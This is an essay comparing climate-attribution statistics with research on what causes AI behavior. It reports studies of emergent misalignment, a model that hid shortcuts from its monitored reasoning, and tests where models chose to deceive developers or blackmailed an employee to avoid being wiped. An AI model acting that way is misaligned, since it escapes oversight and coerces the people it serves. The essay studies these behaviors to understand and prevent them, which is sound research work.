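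The regression magnifies errors in that matrix because it uses the inverse. Suppose the true variance of some combination of measurements is 0.04, but a small set of simulations gives an estimate of 0.004. The regression then gives that combination ten times the correct weight. A common remedy is to blend the estimated matrix with a simple one in which all measurements are equally variable and uncorrelated. If the blending adds 0.02 to each variance, the two figures become 0.06 and 0.024, and the excess weight falls from a factor of ten to 2.5.

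Dethier points out that the blended matrix gives more reliable answers even though it is, if anything, a less accurate description of the climate's fluctuations. On this view, a statistical model is a tool, and it may misdescribe the underlying mechanism as long as its probabilities are right.

To use fingerprints, AI researchers would therefore need only a reliable enough way to predict which behaviors a given cause changes and by roughly how much, rather than a true and complete theory of training.

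### When everything is rising

Another objection is that regressions between series that trend over time can show strong links where none exist. A random walk, for example, is a series that changes by a random amount each year. If a researcher regresses one random walk on an unrelated one, the relationship is often significant by the usual test. Global temperature and the simulations that scientists compare it with both have trends.

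Cummins and colleagues examined whether this undermines the climate results. It does not threaten detection, because a detection test assumes that the climate has not changed, and under that assumption there is no trend to mislead researchers. But attribution is at risk even if scientists have accounted for every cause. If errors in the simulated forcing build up year after year, the regression can attribute warming to the wrong cause.

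Their defense of the method can be illustrated with a simple equation for the planet's energy balance:

C dT/dt = F − λ(T − T₀)

T is the global temperature, T₀ its level before industrialization, F the forcing and C the heat capacity. λ is the rate at which the planet sheds extra heat as it warms. The long-run trend in T follows F/λ, and everything else in the temperature record is fluctuation that does not accumulate. Now suppose that a climate model has its own value, λ′, and that its forcing has the right shape over time but is α times too large. The trend in its temperature follows αF/λ′. The real and simulated trends are then copies of one curve at different sizes, and they cancel if the analyst multiplies the simulation by

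β = λ′ ÷ (αλ)

and subtracts it from the observations. This β is the scaling factor, so the equation also explains what a scaling factor corrects. Statisticians call series that cancel in this way cointegrated, and a regression between them gives trustworthy estimates.

Data can show whether the real series cancel. Cummins and colleagues regressed yearly global average temperatures from 1880 to 2014 on simulations from each of 13 climate models. They then tested whether the remainder wandered like a random walk or kept returning to its average. A test statistic below −4.40 would rule out wandering at the 1% level, and all 13 fell between −6.4 and −8.5. They conclude that attribution of the global average is "very likely not spurious regression". Their tests do not cover other variables or the patterns across regions and heights.

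The same analysis shows how observations correct poor models. The scaling factors for greenhouse gases ranged from 0.59 to 1.32, which means the models simulated between about 0.9 and 2.0 K of greenhouse warming. After scaling, the estimates ranged from 0.93 to 1.47 K, and for 12 of the 13 models they exceeded the total observed warming.

AI researchers face the same problem with trends but lack this defense. From one release to the next, developers have tended to use more computing power and more reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards high-scoring answers. Any behavior that has also become more common will correlate with both. Climate scientists can expect their trends to cancel because, according to physics, a shared forcing drives them. Nobody has an equation for how the rate of deception should change with the amount of reinforcement learning.

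### OpenAI's goblins

The closest AI case to a climate attribution is OpenAI's investigation of a harmless habit in its models. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, and how the company's researchers looked for the cause.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its responses asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

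This was informal detection. ChatGPT writes so many responses that sampling error must have been tiny, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much the use of an ordinary word varies between releases. The researcher had also suggested the words after noticing them, which is the selection problem the IPCC describes for the Sahel.

OpenAI was not especially worried until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became even more common. It then found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as all other responses. OpenAI argued that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly.

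That argument is fingerprint reasoning, since it compares the patterns that two causes would leave. It is weaker than the climate version because nobody had worked out what pattern the rival cause, a fashion in human writing, would leave. A fashion among people who write playfully about science or games would also show up mainly when users asked for a nerdy style. The quirk's concentration under the Nerdy instructions rules out a fashion that affected all of the model's writing equally, but it doesn't distinguish a fashion that those instructions bring out from a fault in training. OpenAI accepts that the instructions explained part of the quirk.

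The researchers suspected training because the words seemed to become more common with successive releases. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to help compare answers that a model had written during reinforcement learning. They matched answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

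Here OpenAI inspected the suspected cause directly instead of inferring it from its effects. By chance, a reward unaffected by goblins would favor them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI does not say how many datasets it checked, but 76.2% requires at least 21, with 16 of them positive. If the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would be positive by chance about once in 75 tries, and the same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because the reward had already stood out in the same comparison.

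The finding did not explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy instructions, since training applied the reward only when those instructions were present. To test whether the habit had transferred, the researchers tracked the rate of goblin mentions with and without the instructions as training progressed. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

This is also fingerprint reasoning, and it is the most convincing instance in the investigation because the researchers had the hypothesis before they made the comparison. But another influence on all of the model's answers could have raised both rates together, and the researchers had no theory predicting that the proportions should match.

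OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop helped the habit spread. Some of the playful answers that earned rewards mentioned creatures, so the model mentioned creatures more often, and some of its answers then became examples for later fine-tuning. When the researchers searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples with goblins and gremlins. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. This search was also direct inspection, and it established that the data contained these examples but not how much they contributed to the habit.

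OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. When employees noticed that the model mentioned goblins unusually often in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions.

The evidence that the reward raised the use of "goblin" is strong, mostly because OpenAI could inspect the reward directly. But the researchers interpreted the concentration in Nerdy after they had seen it, and they never had a predicted size to check. Nobody knew whether a reward with this bias, used in this share of training, should raise the use of "goblin" by 20% or by 2,000%, so the size of the observed rise could neither support the explanation nor count against it. The reward might account for all of the rise or for a tenth of it. OpenAI had observations but no predicted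 effects to put in the regression, so it could not estimate a scaling factor.

Direct inspection fills only part of this gap. Climate scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air very accurately, but they could not work out from that measurement alone how much warming the gas had caused.

### What scaling laws predict

The best candidate for the missing model is a set of formulas called scaling laws, which predict a model's pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each word or fragment that comes next in the text, researchers take the probability that the model gave it, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A common scaling law has the form

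L = E + A/Nʳ + B/Dˢ

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the amount of training text. Researchers fit the other five numbers to smaller training runs, then use the formula to forecast the loss of a bigger one.

Biderman and colleagues write that these forecasts are good enough for developers to use in planning training runs and noticing early when a run is going wrong, but they see very little forecasting of this kind for behavior. Researchers describe a model's behavior in detail after training, but seldom predict it beforehand.

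Even changes in loss can be hard to explain. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published loss figures for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Two days later, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analyzed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR fitted two straight lines to the results of models released since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

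The exact figure depends on the fit. METR's range is four to ten times, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). Techkoll also reports that two broad indexes of AI capability show no matching break. Some METR researchers have proposed that this may be because models also differ in how well they use longer answers, a skill that affects the indexes but not the loss.

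Some people question whether the break is real. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used little test data.

Its cause is also open to dispute. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had to spare. gw does not claim to be certain of this, only that other explanations need to beat it. A scaling law could help by predicting how far the loss should have fallen with the extra computing power, but outsiders would need to know how much computing power went into each model.

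Even a law that predicted loss perfectly would not predict most of what concerns people about AI behavior. Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to be honest and harmless (Kaplan, 2026). The goblin reward was applied during that stage, so no formula for pretraining loss could have predicted its effects. Models with similar losses can also differ in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026).

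Researchers also can't tell from the loss which abilities a model will have. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A scaling law is like the energy-balance equation in this respect, which gives a global average but no pattern.

### Forecasts of behavior

Other researchers try to forecast particular behaviors, with some success on narrow questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, explains that extrapolation works for loss but fails for abilities that appear abruptly. Researchers can use smaller models or an early stage of the same training run to partly forecast whether a model will memorize a given passage. A law fitted to small models can also predict whether an ability will appear in models trained with up to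 four times as much computing power.

Researchers are beginning to predict the size of effects, which the goblins investigation did not do. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for forecasting the side effects of fine-tuning before it happens. One test used ordinary instruction-following examples, some of which discussed safety and none of which had openly harmful content. Before fine-tuning, the model, Qwen3-14B, gave unsafe answers 40.75% of the time. The table converts the published rates into changes from that starting point.

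| Fine-tuning examples | Predicted rise (points) | Observed rise (points) | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion of safety | 11.35 | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Some discussion of safety | 6.50 | 1.10 | 0.17 |

The method got the direction right in both cases and correctly ranked the two datasets, but its predictions were about three and six times too large. The last column is a crude scaling factor, and a climate scientist who found values this far below 1 would suspect the model. Chance could also explain the rises of 4.10 and 1.10 points, which are no bigger than the differences that Chang and colleagues, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos, found between models trained with the same recipe. Still, a prediction that can be wrong by a factor of six is more useful than none, because researchers can measure the error and try to reduce it.

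Studies of a model's internal activity can also make forecasts, but mostly about a model that already exists. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) uses a model's activity while it reads a prompt to predict its activity while it answers. The predicted activity contains some information about whether the answer will involve deception or self-harm. This could be valuable for monitoring, but it does not identify what in training made the model deceptive, just as tomorrow's weather forecast does not explain why the climate has warmed.

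*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest in form to the climate regression. It estimates how 12 features of a test situation affect the rate at which 23 models take unauthorized actions. Half of the features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a model pursuing a goal, and half were not. The two groups explained about equal amounts of the behavior. The analysis guards against circularity, which is using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. But the features describe the situation, not the model's training, and the researchers estimated the effects without a theory of how large they should be. Järviniemi and colleagues call for theories of AI decision-making that experiments can test.

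Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI should explain why training produces a behavior, because someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs and still not know what drives it. Dethier's account of climate statistics suggests that attribution can work without a full explanation. A reliable curve would supply a fingerprint and an expected size even if no one understood it.

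A curve would not, however, limit the rival explanations, and the lack of theory matters most for this problem. Training has no common unit like watts per square meter, so researchers cannot compare the strength of a reward, a batch of documents and a change of instructions and dismiss the ones that are too weak. Experiments have also shown that causes that seem very weak can have broad effects. Researchers have made models misbehave across many subjects by training them on aesthetic preferences, or on scatological answers to ordinary questions. These results make it hard to rule out a cause because it seems implausible.

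### A profile instead of one rate

Those experiments are examples of emergent misalignment, which researchers first found by training models on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behavior that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training data. Both the question and the bad content of the answer must fall outside that subject, and the model's behavior must have changed for some reason other than a loss of ability. This excludes a model that gives more bad medical advice after being trained on bad medical advice, and a model that gives harmful answers because it has become confused.

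Most studies have reported the effect as a single rate of misaligned answers. Domingues and colleagues instead report a profile of eight behaviors: toxic content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, made-up facts and sycophancy. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each behavior. They fine-tuned 8 open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, and compared each fine-tuned model with the original.

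Several precautions help to distinguish the effect from results that only look like it. The benchmark leaves out test items on the subject of the fine-tuning, so a model trained on insecure code isn't scored on whether it writes malware. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers, and the controls showed almost no increase in misalignment. They measured ability and coherence separately to catch models that had simply become worse.

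The main finding is that models with nearly the same overall rate can have very different profiles. Climate scientists stopped relying on the global average for much the same reason. Earlier work on emergent misalignment had suggested that different causes might leave distinctive patterns. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to recommend harmful things directly.

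Climate scientists, however, could use physical models to predict which pattern to expect, whereas EMERGE measures the pattern without establishing what it means. Researchers have at least three explanations for why narrow training has such broad effects. The training may strengthen a villainous persona that the model already contains, the model may infer a harmful intention from the examples, or the training process may favor broad changes over narrow ones. Domingues and colleagues observe that these explanations lead to competing predictions, but that nobody has been able to test them against one another because their supporters used different models, data and training methods.

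A shared profile makes such a test possible if supporters of each account say in advance which of the eight behaviors should increase. Supporters of the persona account might predict that most of them increase together whatever the dataset, while supporters of the intention account might predict that the profile depends on the harm implied by the examples. If those are the predictions, 104 fine-tuned models would be a reasonable set on which to test them. The eight behaviors may be correlated, so they could provide fewer than eight independent pieces of evidence.

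Researchers can also measure a fingerprint instead of predicting it from theory. They train a model on a suspected cause, record the resulting profile, and compare it with the behavior of the model they want to explain. This works only if the same cause produces much the same profile each time. EMERGE does not show whether it does, because it used one seed for each combination of model and dataset. Chang and colleagues' jailbreak results suggest that it may not, because the failure patterns identified the training run much better than the data recipe.

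## Controlled experiments, and the models they are run on

A researcher who trains a model on a suspected cause to measure its fingerprint is already running an experiment, and may not need the fingerprint. Climate scientists infer causes from patterns because they have only one Earth. AI researchers can train a second model with one part of the training changed. If everything else stays the same, any difference between the two models must come from that change. The researchers then don't need a theory of what the change should do, or a regression to separate its effect from those of other causes.

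The ability to run controlled experiments is the best reason to think that AI researchers have an easier task than climate scientists, and some experiments support this. But the researcher has to assume that the two models differ by more than two training runs of the same recipe would, and that nothing changed except what they meant to change. To explain the behavior of a model in public use, the researcher must also assume that the ingredient has the same effect in that model, which was trained with a different recipe and is usually much larger.

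### What a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of experiment that climate scientists cannot. They tested whether language models misbehave partly because they are trained on so much text about misbehaving AI, from safety research, news and science fiction. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The models differed only in what their training text contained about AI.

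The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text, including its documents about AI. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove documents about AI, which took out 9.3% of the pretraining text, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. They trained the remaining two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents written by other AI models, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems choosing a harmful action when the stakes were high, and the other's described AI systems choosing a good one.

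The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers to avoid being replaced. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over to situations the documents had not described. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

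| What the model read | Questions the documents covered | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus good examples | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and almost all of it carried over to the held-out questions. The benefit of filtering carried over too. The bad examples raised misalignment by 6 points on the questions they covered but did not raise it on the held-out questions, so the model trained on them may have learned how certain stories end without becoming more inclined to misbehave in general.

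Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training and tested them again with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained only on ordinary text. The effect of the bad examples reversed, and the model trained on them ended up less misaligned than the one that was not. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to correct in post-training if the model has already been trained on examples of it.

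### One run per condition

The error bars on the results show how much one model's score varies across eight formats of each question (four wordings, each with the two answers in both orders). Tice and colleagues pretrained each condition only once because of the cost, so they have no direct measure of how much scores vary between training runs. They cite research that found training to be stable across seeds, including the PolyPythias study by van der Wal and colleagues, but in that study two of the ten runs at the largest model size went badly wrong.

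The break-even test from climate science is useful here. With one run per condition, a difference passes the usual 5% test only if it is at least 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, times the standard deviation between runs. Dividing each difference by 2.8 therefore gives the largest standard deviation between runs at which it would still pass.

| Change to the ordinary text | Change in misaligned choices (points) | Largest standard deviation between runs that it survives (points) |
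|---|---|---|
| Good examples added | −36 | 13.0 |
| AI filtered out | −14 | 5.1 |
| Bad examples added | +6 | 2.2 |

Chang and colleagues' figure of 3.44 points came from smaller models and a test of jailbreaks. If the variation here is similar, the effects of good examples and of filtering are real, but the effect of bad examples could easily be due to chance. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 graphics processor. If runs vary by 4 points, telling whether a 6-point difference is real would take ten runs in each of the two conditions, or about 400,000 hours in total.

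Tice and colleagues also used a design that needs less training. They started with the model pretrained on ordinary text and added the synthetic documents only in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that made up the last 9% of the original training. In other versions, they added the documents in a short extra stage after midtraining. Models that branch from one pretraining run share its peculiarities, so a difference between them cannot come from the pretraining seed. In tests before post-training, good examples lowered misalignment more when they were added later, and bad examples raised it more. This is better evidence that bad examples do harm than the 6-point difference between separate runs.

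If compute time is proportional to the amount of text, a branch at midtraining takes about 1,800 hours, and ten branches together take less time than one full run. But all ten start from the same pretraining run, and a claim about the data recipe in general still requires several pretraining runs.

### Changing more than one thing

Even with many runs, an experiment shows only that some aspect of the change made the difference. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) came close to publishing a striking result that had a mundane explanation. To study how easily emergent misalignment can be cured, they fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again.

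About 40 safe examples were enough to make the misaligned answers largely disappear, and the model stayed well behaved even when the researchers returned to the risky advice. A little good data seemed to have made the model immune to it.

Both sets used the same questions, so only the safety of the answers should have differed. But the safe answers, which another AI model had written, were also much longer. When Rao and colleagues rewrote them to about the same length as the risky ones, the immunity vanished, and they could make the model misaligned again. The apparently rapid cure also largely disappeared, they report. They tested only one model, so length may matter less in others, but the mistake would have been easy to miss in any of them.

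The format of the data can matter as much as its content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) converted sets of harmful examples between requests for advice and computer code while keeping their meaning. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. If a researcher found that bad medical advice caused more misalignment than insecure code, the difference could therefore come from the format rather than the subject.

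The filtering in Tice and colleagues' experiment also changed two things, because the model was trained on less text about AI and saw some other documents more than once. The repetition probably made little difference, since the filtered model scored about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability. But that is a judgment about plausibility, like those climate scientists make when deciding which rival explanations to take seriously. The IPCC's requirement that rival explanations must fail therefore applies to experiments too. Experiments have fewer rivals to rule out, because only things that changed along with the intended ingredient qualify. A researcher has to think of each rival first, but can then remove it by matching it across conditions and training again.

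### The same documents with different effects

A training ingredient may also have no fixed effect to measure. The climate regression relies on the assumption that responses to different forcings add together, but experiments on midtraining suggest that the effects of training ingredients often do not.

Some of those experiments had encouraging results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models were supposed to behave, before any fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how well such effects persist when the fine-tuning changes.

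The researchers invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, so that nothing in the models' earlier training data would interfere. They trained some models on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on the same amount about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which the fairness rules and the lowest price both led to the same crew, so the examples did not show which motive was the right one.

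The documents largely determined which motive each model acted on. On new assignments where the motives conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with assignments in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. After fine-tuning on the altered set, the model that had read about the charter followed it only 13% of the time.

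With the original examples, the profit model followed the charter at most 8% of the time, so the choice of documents made a difference of at least 82 percentage points. With the 164 replacements, the same choice made a difference of at most 13 points, because no model can follow the charter less than 0% of the time. The effects of the documents and the examples therefore don't add in percentage points. They might add on another scale, such as log-odds, but a researcher would have to find that scale by experiment.

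The effect of the charter documents also depended on the kind of fine-tuning. In a different model, the documents raised rule-following by 34 points when the researchers fine-tuned on written examples, but by only 8 when they used reinforcement learning on the same task. The effect on rules that appeared in the documents but never in the examples varied by model. One model followed these rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without training on the documents, and a smaller model followed them 37% of the time, compared with 26%.

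Baines and colleagues mostly trained one model per condition, on a simple invented task. But the drop from 90% to 13% is far too large for the random seed to explain, and they found the same sensitivity in models of several sizes. The drop also did not show in conversation, where the model that now usually broke the charter still described it correctly and endorsed it about as often as before.

Whether effects add affects how many experiments researchers need. Suppose a recipe has ten ingredients that might matter. If their effects add, eleven runs are enough to estimate them all, apart from noise: one with the original recipe and ten that each change one ingredient. If any combination might have its own effect, testing every combination takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, runs. Statisticians have designs that require far fewer, but these assume that most combinations have no effect of their own, which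 is the assumption in doubt.

### From the stand-in to the frontier model

None of these experiments used a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. They used stand-ins, which were either much smaller than the models people worry about or specially trained to show a particular fault. (Researchers call the specially trained kind "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.) A climate simulation with one forcing changed is also a controlled experiment on a stand-in. An AI researcher who experiments on a small model to explain a large one has to make the same kind of inference from the stand-in to the real system, and so loses most of the advantage of being able to experiment.

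How much researchers lose by experimenting on a model instead of the real system depends on their reasons for applying the results to that system. Climate scientists have two good reasons. Their models use the physical laws that govern the real atmosphere, even if they approximate many processes. Climate scientists can also check their results against the observed record by looking at what the fitted effects leave unexplained.

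AI stand-ins have one advantage over climate models in that they are real language models rather than simulations. They have much the same design as frontier models, and their developers train them with similar methods on overlapping text. Biologists rely on a similar argument for mice. The LessWrong essay *on model organisms 1* points out that biologists consider such animals representative because they share a common ancestor with the species of interest and evolution has shaped them toward the same objective. A fine-tuned copy of a model shares ancestry with the original in this sense, but a small model from a university and a large one from a company are only similar in design and training, and no known law describes how behavior should change with size.

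In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an attempt at replication, in which the company trained a model the size of its o4-mini on Tice and colleagues' documents. OpenAI trained one version on about 340 million tokens of good examples, another on a similar amount of bad examples, and a third on neither. It then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks to teach all three to reason, without any safety training.

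The three versions ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, though the differences were smaller, and smaller still on the held-out questions. On seven tests of behavior in conversation, the version trained on good examples and the version trained on bad ones mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

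OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI in the story behaved. If so, the improvement in the conversation tests came from the topic rather than the AI's example, and the researchers could see this only because they had included a version trained on bad examples.

The replication supports the narrow claim that such documents affect answers to questions that closely resemble them. It does not show why the broader effect faded. OpenAI's model was larger, had a different kind of post-training, was trained on the documents at a different stage and reasoned before answering. Any of these differences could explain the result, and so could the tests, since Tice and colleagues never measured how their own models behaved as agents. Testing whether size matters would require varying it while keeping everything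 else the same.

### A cure that made another model worse

Results can fail to carry over even between closely related models. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average these over misaligned answers, average them over good answers, and subtract one average from the other. The result is called a misalignment direction, and removing it from the activations while the model runs should make the model behave better. Earlier researchers had found that models with emergent misalignment shared nearly the same direction even when their harmful training data differed. That would have been useful, because researchers could then have used a direction found in one stand-in model to diagnose or repair other models.

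Li, Dai and colleagues found that the similarity between directions depended on the format of the data. They measured it with cosine similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In versions of one open model, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04.

They then tried to use the direction from one model to repair the other. The version trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code version raised it to 15.28%. Both versions came from the same 32-billion-parameter model and differed only in their fine-tuning data. This is a single test, but a researcher who had studied only the insecure-code version would have recommended a treatment that more than tripled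 the rate of misaligned answers in the medical-advice version.

In the same experiments, a prompt's distance from the training data carried over much better as a predictor of misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues measured this distance in the model's activations for 822 test prompts, before any harmful fine-tuning. The farther away a prompt was, the less misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the prompts in groups and reported each model's best layer, both of which inflate the figure, but the relationship appeared across many layers.

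In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations from before fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful a model's answers would be. So a rule about where misbehavior will spread may transfer between models even when the internal details do not, and it could also supply fingerprints.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) seeks a more general rule. It presents a framework of formulas for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, tested on several models and training methods. If measurements of those pressures agree between small and large models, that agreement would be a much better reason than family resemblance to trust small models as stand-ins for large ones.

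### Damaged stand-ins

Training a stand-in model to have a particular fault may also damage it in other ways. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested three published collections of such models. Most expressed less consistent preferences than the models they came from, and many followed instructions less well. One model used its reasoning format correctly every time before its makers trained it to defer to users, but only 56% of the time afterwards.

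Some stand-ins also repeated their training material. Researchers had trained one family on documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4, and 15.2% of 18,584 answers mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 such answers, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt. For example, when asked what had inspired the author of a book, one of these models named PRISM-4.

Replies to the post disputed how bad this is. One of the people who built the models said the training had not included reasoning, which probably explains the broken format. Another commenter considered most of the evidence weak, because the loss of general knowledge was very small and a model trained to be poetic or flattering will naturally follow precise instructions less well. The leaked training text is harder to dismiss, and it is a particular problem for studies that test whether auditors can discover a hidden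 fault, because a model that keeps mentioning its training documents makes the fault too easy to find.

How much realism a stand-in needs depends on its purpose. The post *Three types of model organism* distinguishes stand-ins that represent a worst case from those meant to resemble the models they stand in for. A safety measure that works on a deliberately difficult model has passed a useful test, even if no developer would produce that model by accident. But a researcher who wants to know what causes deception in a released model needs a stand-in that resembles it.

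### Who can run the experiment

Developers can avoid some of these problems by experimenting on the model itself. They have the data, the training code and copies saved at different stages, so they can start from a copy made before post-training and repeat post-training without a suspect reward. This is a controlled experiment on the real system, which climate scientists have never been able to run. Repeating a frontier model's pretraining costs far more, so even a developer is likely to use a smaller model for that, as OpenAI did.

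People outside the company have fewer options. If the developer has published the weights, they can fine-tune the model and see what changes, but they can't repeat its training without the data and the recipe. Otherwise, they can often only send the model prompts and read its answers. They can still run controlled experiments on the prompts, like those of Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues. Such experiments can show what brings out a behavior, but not what in training caused it.

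Outsiders who study a commercial model usually don't know what went into it. Climate scientists are better off in this respect, because they know fairly well how much carbon dioxide people added to the air, though the history of some other forcings, such as haze from pollution, is uncertain. Baines and colleagues write that their methods may not reflect what frontier companies do, and that more openness would help settle whether their results apply. Only the companies can check how good the researchers' stand-ins are.

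### Accidental experiments

Climate scientists sometimes get a natural experiment on the real Earth. In June 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted and put 20 to 30 million tons of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie*. The gas turned into a haze of acid droplets that reflected sunlight. The haze took about six months to spread around the globe and start cooling it, which gave scientists time to forecast the cooling.

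Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1992), in *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*, used a climate model to forecast the eruption's effect on climate. They assumed that its haze would be nearly twice as thick as the haze from the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico. The model predicted that 1991 would still be one of the warmest years on record, and that strong cooling would begin late that year and peak late in 1992.

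The Earth reached its coolest point late in 1992 and then gradually recovered, as the model had predicted, Discover (1994) reported. The model had also correctly predicted unusually cool summers in the interiors of continents. The cooling may have been as large as 0.4°C over much of the Earth, according to *FIRE and MUD*, the USGS collection of research on the eruption.

The eruption was not a controlled experiment, because there was no second Earth without an eruption, and an El Niño was warming the planet at the same time. But scientists had measured both the haze and the temperature better than after any earlier eruption, and the haze had a stronger effect than the El Niño. The forecast could have been wrong about the size, timing or pattern of the effect. Its success was evidence that an effect calculated with a climate model also held for the Earth.

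AI developers have accidents too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes one in which Google mistakenly applied a training penalty to a model's written reasoning. The model then mentioned its shortcuts less often but did not take fewer of them. A developer can learn more from such a mistake than climate scientists could from the eruption of Pinatubo, because the developer can train again without the mistake and compare the results.

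However, an accident in a small training run does not test whether small models are a good guide to large ones. To test that, a developer would have to publish a forecast in advance, as Hansen and colleagues did. It would use experiments on small models to predict how a planned change to the training recipe would alter the behavior of its next large model, including by how much and in which situations, and publish the prediction before the large model finished training.

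## Cause: what a successful fix does and does not show

Developers who can retrain a model can also repair it, which gives them more control over what they study than climate scientists have over the Earth. A case from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows that a repair can work without proving what was wrong.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. In one test, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle canceled the wipe. Anthropic's post for general readers, *Teaching Claude why*, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. In a longer technical post, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how the company reduced the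 behavior and what they think caused it.

### Three explanations for the blackmail

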